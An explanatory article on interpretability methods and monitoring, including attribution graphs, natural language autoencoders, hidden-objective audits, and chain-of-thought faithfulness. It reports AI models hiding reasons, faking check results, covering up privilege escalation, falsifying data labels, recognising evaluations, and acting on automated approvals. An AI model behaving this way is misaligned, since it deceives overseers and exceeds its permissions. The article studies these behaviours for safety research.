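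An auditor with only the transcript might suspect a copying error or a deliberate cover-up. The text translations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

In this case, ignoring the tool gave the user the correct number. The same mechanism could let a wrong estimate override a correct tool result, for instance if a lender's model estimated an applicant's debt ratio before calling the software that calculates it. The graph does not show why the earlier answer received more attention or why the model did not mention the conflict. A further test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the answer changed to 492.

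### How often a trace succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal and concerns one model in early 2025. Their published examples come from the successes, and they believe even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since re-implemented the method for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

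A trace that lacks an expected feature is hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing them changed the rhyme, so the model had apparently planned the word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. An auditor who found no feature for ethnicity in the graph of a loan refusal would face the same uncertainty.

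Successful interventions must also be interpreted carefully, because the usual procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer will necessarily agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Even a graph that predicts the model's output may show the wrong steps leading to it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examined a toy model whose mechanism was known. The transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the actual path. The standard penalty for active features can encourage this. Preliminary evidence suggests the same problem occurs in real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits. In the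 loan case, a model that inferred unstable income from the employment gap, and refused the loan for that reason, might appear to have refused it directly because of the gap. The applicant would not learn that proof of steady income could have helped.

### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information attention moves between positions, but not why the model moves it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The model wrote "DAG", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly directed attention to the other words. In the arithmetic case, this gap means the graph can't explain why the model gave more weight to its own answer than to the tool's. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method that explains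 attention patterns through interactions between features and includes them in the graph.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. The LessWrong forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* points out that error terms often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially with complex or rare prompts. A decision about a job applicant may therefore be harder to explain if the applicant has an unusual work history.

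Each graph explains a single token, so long outputs take more work. If the model answers with the one word "refuse", one graph may be enough, but a 300-word refusal letter would need at least 300. If the model writes a long chain of thought before answering, the graph for "refuse" might lead back only to the previous sentence, such as "the income is not stable enough". The analyst would then need more graphs to find out where that sentence came from.

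### Many circuits that pass the same tests

A trace with none of these gaps might still be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

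The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the activations, and found about 536 readings per circuit on average and 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that carried out each algorithm's steps. To pass the causal test, changing the neurons had to affect the model's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

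The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity either. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, which is somewhat encouraging for language models because they use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks so needs to show why.

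More than one account of the internal steps behind a refusal may therefore pass the tests. As with training documents, experts for the two sides could present incompatible circuits that are both valid. They would still have to agree on the result of any particular experiment, such as whether deleting the sentence about employment, or suppressing a specified set of neurons, reversed the decision. Such results are firmer evidence than the explanation that connects them. For some purposes, the explanation need not be unique. A developer who wants to stop a model from penalising career breaks needs an explanation that predicts which change will work, and several might do so equally well.

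Researchers also need to rule out explanations that they would have found in almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

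### The return to neurons

Researchers use transcoders, error terms and hand-labelled features because neurons seem unreadable. In 2026 several groups questioned whether researchers needed to avoid neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Their main test was grammatical: after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They took m to be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

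faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging out only the circuit, which should bring the same ratio close to 0.

In the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests, matching the autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from that output. Neurons are part of the original model, so using them requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error. A score close to 1 does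 not show that a circuit is unique, since many different circuits could reach it.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, says preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In Anthropic's study of a small model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

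Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. That evidence included a circuit Cammarata helped find, in which an image model seemed to store the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons. Re-examination found no later neuron that read this combination. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts turn out to have grown from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

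Two studies in November 2026 provided more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

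*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, since the answers are John the Ripper and the apostle John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

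*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from a group called inneratom-ai (2026), is about the number of neurons rather than their clarity. The group tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss as Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for a person to follow even if each had a clear label.

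This is consistent with the finding that 200 neurons can be enough, because keeping the loss low means preserving everything the model does, while Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the choice between two verbs. A loan decision is also a choice between two outputs, so a small circuit might account for it. But the model has to base that choice on a long file, so the result for short sentences about parents and athletes may not hold.

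### Two teams change their priorities

Two leading teams had stopped making it their main aim to understand whole networks, even as some researchers were becoming more hopeful about doing so. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

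Nanda explains the reasons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement. One was a case at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly behaved in misalignment tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This appeared to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so the evaluation could proceed. The method did not rely on a near-complete understanding of the model.

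The other reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent months improving their scores for reconstructing activations without learning whether they were useful. On practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Features are therefore more useful at the start of an investigation, when an analyst has no idea why the model refused a loan, than for checking a specific suspicion, such as whether employment gaps led to the refusal.

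Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's long-term goal had been to break models down fully into interpretable components, but that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude and other systems have also taken harmful actions that need investigating, which often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

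Researchers returning to neurons have begun to run the kind of practical tests Nanda recommends. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is closer to what a lender would need if it suspected that its model penalised career breaks.

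## Translating internal states into text

A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations into sentences anyone can read, whereas neurons and attribution graphs give an analyst a list of components to interpret. Given an activation taken just after the lender's model processes the mention of eight months without work, it might return "applicant with unstable income, refusal likely to follow". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, and Anthropic uses it to examine Claude models before release. Checking whether the sentences are true is much harder than reading them.

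### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the model under study. The target copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a short description, or readout. The reconstructor sees only the readout and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

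L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that text, and E is the average over many examples. Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder leaves 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

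An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it hasn't been trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer to write readouts that led to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor continued to learn from the same readouts. This raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

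### How a false description can score well

A false description can still produce a low loss. If the verbalizer writes "dismissed for theft" whenever a file mentions an employment gap, the reconstructor, which trains alongside it, would learn to turn that phrase into the activation for an employment gap. The error would then be small even though the description is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

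*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example that the loss can also fail to reward a true description. An activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The readout "horizontal" correctly rules out two directions. But if the reconstructor guesses "right", it is correct half the time and has a squared error of 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The average error without the readout was also 2, so including this true information does not lower the loss.

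The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the readouts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. The first training stage helps keep the text meaningful. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

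An autoencoder's reconstruction score can also rise while its readouts become less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on a small Qwen model and tested them at intervals. Every test result improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the readouts became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

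### English prompts and Russian replies

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an example in which the model replied in Russian to a depressed user who was writing in English at 3 a.m., with a glass of vodka and their mother asleep in the next room.

Readouts from the part of the message before "vodka" already described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. To test whether "vodka" had prompted the Russian reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted the languages that the readouts mentioned. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began writing in it, while other foreign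 languages hardly appeared.

None of this explained why the model was trying to work out the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint cues to the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

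The champagne test showed experimentally that the word "vodka" was not necessary for the Russian reply, but the link to training data was an inference. Finding the data proved that the faulty pairs existed, not that they had caused the behaviour. Showing that would require a further test, such as retraining the model without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the data caused the switching.

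The readouts may not have been necessary either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 included the faulty pairs among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Those guesses could have led a developer to search the data. But the readouts gave the researchers evidence for this guess over others.

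### How much of the text is true

Readouts often contain confabulations, which are false details in an explanation. In one case, while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, a readout quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the readouts' claims against the text Opus 4.6 had been reading. The text supported about 64% of claims about general themes, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, a readout for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes. If a readout described the loan applicant as "dismissed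 from a warehouse in Leeds", an analyst could take it as some evidence that the model had represented a job loss, but should not rely on the details about the warehouse or Leeds.

Error rates are higher for the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of their claims. Yet another model, given only the readout, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A readout can therefore carry a lot of information even when most of its claims are wrong or unsupported. In the autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant.

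These figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from a Qwen autoencoder, also does not address whether readouts describe the model's later computation. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about what a model intends or suspects. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce errors by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the same limit applies, because the judge could reward only claims it could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the readouts became vague.

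Researchers can test a claim about a model's internal state by editing the readout. The readouts for the carrot couplet suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end it with "rabbit", as an earlier Claude model had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the readout to fit "mouse" instead, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A similar edit changed the model's answers in a test that rewarded even numbers.

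The rhyme edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. A successful edit is good evidence that the readout captured something the model used, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the plan may have had its main effect at another layer or the reconstructor may have reproduced it badly.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but a text readout of its internal state included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

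Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how common this was by taking readouts at 50 random points in each transcript and flagging the transcript if any readout referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

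Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added an activation pattern associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted the pattern. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in each evaluation.

This supports using the measure for comparisons, but the percentages themselves mean little, because they depend on how many points the researchers sampled and on their decision to count a transcript after a single hit. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 sampled points often missed the relevant passage. Each readout takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider reading every point impractical for transcripts longer than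 about 10,000 tokens.

### Audits with a known answer

Anthropic also uses readouts to investigate misconduct. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. According to the readouts, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection. That is plausible, but there is no independent record of the model's motive. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how far to rely on an interpretability tool without ground truth, a known correct answer to compare its output with. Researchers can create ground truth by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking auditors to find it.

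In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues made up 52 flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even for omelettes. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the flaws were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. The model also exploited flaws it had not practised on, which suggests it had learned a general goal of getting high scores.

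Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three of them could search a sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, every team received one example of the strange behaviour and had to explain its root cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with access to the data succeeded.

One researcher succeeded in 90 minutes, the fastest time. The winning team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse-autoencoder features it activated until one led to the documents about reward models. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well, although the team's method had looked like a way of extracting hidden knowledge.

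The features had a clearer advantage when the search started from the behaviour itself. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model flaws, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. An outside auditor of a lender's model would also usually lack access to the training data, as one team did.

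In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit a version of the same test model. They trained the natural language autoencoder on generic text that did not include the documents about reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found readouts that linked this to known reward-model biases.

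This is the best evidence that readouts can reveal something a model conceals, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the auditors failed in at least 85% of attempts, and they had help choosing where to look, since the autoencoder read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Another autoencoder, trained on a later layer, produced text about individual biases but not about the idea that connected them. When auditors could search the pretraining documents, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

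The verbalizer also started as a copy of the test model, so its own weights contained some knowledge of those documents. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that readouts can reflect knowledge already in the verbalizer. Such a readout could still lead an auditor to the hidden goal, but it would be weaker evidence that the goal was active at that moment.

Researchers can also test readouts against known answers without giving a model a hidden goal. In another test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. They gave it either the essay or readouts of the activations it produced while reading the essay. The readouts led to more accurate answers for almost every phrasing of the question. Results were similar for bloggers' ages and the periods in which books were written. This suggests that readouts can reveal information that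 a model has but cannot easily report, although the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

### Activation oracles and introspection adapters

An auditor with a specific suspicion may prefer to ask a question about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations and a question about them as input and answer in words. The training set of about a million examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspected a model's internals.

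Asking an oracle a question is risky because it can build a plausible answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names for an answer about electronic locks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. In the loan case, an oracle might recover the sentence about employment and conclude, as any reader could, that the gap probably counted against the applicant.

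An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviours when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of one model different known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to another model fine-tuned from the same original.

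Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and are trained not to confess them. An AI auditor with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that read the model's internals. They also tested it on a Llama version of the model that exploited reward-model flaws. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the goal behind them. The natural language autoencoder helped auditors find the behaviours' common cause but did not help them find significantly more of the behaviours.

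The adapter also often reports behaviours that a model does not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. Even a correct report describes only a general tendency. A lender might learn that its fine-tuned model tends to penalise career breaks, but not whether it penalised a particular applicant for one.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Test models may make these tools look better than they are. Narrow training can leave obvious traces, so an auditor can often succeed by looking for a concept that appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In the loan case, the employment gap is already in the file, so finding it in a readout would not show that it affected the decision.

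Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that arose without deliberate training. In one example, the open model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had caused most of these errors: when an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. The researchers collected many such experiments, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the original transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

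Opus 4.8 predicted no better when it could also use natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders, and neither did GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Autoencoder readouts explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

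The tools in the experiment could only read activations, not change them, so the result is not evidence against tests that do change them, such as the rhyme edit. An analyst studying the loan refusal can also do better by deleting the sentence about employment and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the result a bad sign for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did.

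## Whether a model's own explanation can be trusted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing one line of code that set a reward for even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt it always gave an odd number, so the line of code caused the even answers. A user who saw only the reply could not have known the cause.

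The model appears to have used the reward without writing about it. The researchers edited a text readout of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, then changed the activations to match. Odd answers became more common, and a random change to the activations had a weaker effect. However, the behaviour varies with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The case shows that a cause the model does not mention can decide its answer, but not how often this happens.

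In an earlier case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during a training task not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line that falsely set "No_macro_used" to true. Readouts suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

### Carrying the one

A model can also fully explain a calculation it did not perform. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59. In the attribution graph, one path put the total at roughly 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the one, and then add the tens. That method is correct, but the graph did not show the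 model using it.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions of sums, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add. Training did not require the explanation to match the calculation.

Later training does not make a model's explanations match the real causes of its decisions. When a rater or a judge model scores an explanation, the reward depends on the text, not on the model's activations. As with the rubric on employment gaps, a model that refused an applicant because of the gap but cited the applicant's debts would get the same reward as one that relied on the debts. If raters also dislike explanations that mention career breaks, training will favour the false explanation over an honest one. A developer can reward accuracy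 only when it knows the real cause from another source, as Shenoy and colleagues did when they trained introspection adapters on behaviours they had planted.

A further weakness of explanations requested afterwards is that the model produces them in a new calculation, with the whole conversation in front of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it may then combine clues it had not combined when it first answered. A model asked to explain a refusal could reread the file, find the debts and give them as the reason, much as an outside reader would.

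A model may also repeat an earlier falsehood. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which the model worked on a simulated research project. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and when Apollo asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

### Planting a hint

Researchers measure how often explanations leave out a cause by introducing one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint is probably the reason. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

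Some switches would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, corrected for this. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options. If random switches are spread evenly over the options, the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused is

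α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

Suppose each question has four options, and the model switches to the hinted option on 40% of questions and to a non-hinted option on 10%. Then α is 1 − 0.10/0.80, or 0.875. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 35% of the switches to the hinted option, the corrected rate is 0.35/0.875, or 40%.

Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding made Sonnet's explanations more faithful at first, but the rate at which they mentioned hints levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

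In another experiment, Chen, Benton and colleagues trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

A hint can also distort the steps a model writes down. In one test by Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that their own answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. According to the attribution graph, the model had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. If a loan officer added "I would refuse this one" to a file, the model might similarly produce a calculation that seemed to confirm the officer's opinion.

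These 2025 figures describe older models, but the method has limits with newer ones too. It measures only the influences that researchers plant. Researchers must also decide what counts as an admission, since a model may mention a hint and still reach its answer independently. Developers of most leading models now show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so outside researchers may be testing the summary rather than the reasoning itself.

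### What GPT-6 Astra leaves out

Developers and governments have become interested in a broader property called monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

OpenAI tests this by having a second model, the monitor, read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra did. The monitor may have to detect whether a planted hint changed the answer, identify the steps Astra took to solve a problem, or judge whether it cheated. The score combines two rates:

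score = (share of positive cases detected) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the negative cases. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that detects 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72.

Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less evidence than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When Astra's reasoning was longer, most of the gap disappeared, except in two tests. One of them added a patient's opinion to health questions as the planted influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

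When Astra got around the rules of an impossible coding task, its reasoning often described the workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol's reasoning more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording can mislead a reader much as concealment would.

Astra was nevertheless more honest than Sol about its actions. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, for instance by claiming checks they had not run, Sol made misleading statements four times as often. A user can compare such claims with the commands the model ran. Claims about reasons, for which Astra's reasoning became less useful, are much harder to check.

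The nearest comparable figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 concerns awareness of being tested, which a model can act on without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

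### When the text has to carry part of the work

Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without it. While a language model produces one token, information moves only upward through its layers, so a model with 100 layers has only about 100 stages in which one result can build on another. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, and the next round of calculation can build on it. If a task needs a thousand steps in sequence and has no shortcut, the model has to put intermediate results into the text.

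OpenAI's tests offer some support for this argument, because Astra did not seem able to hide the reasoning a task required inside ordinary, unrelated text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also considers chain-of-thought monitoring surprisingly helpful, especially for the most complex tasks.

Investigators can also use a model's reasoning to settle questions that a record of its actions leaves open. In simulated security exercises run by AISI, Astra often asked for permission before acting outside the agreed scope. It sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. Without that reasoning, an investigator could have concluded that the model mistook the replies for a person's consent.

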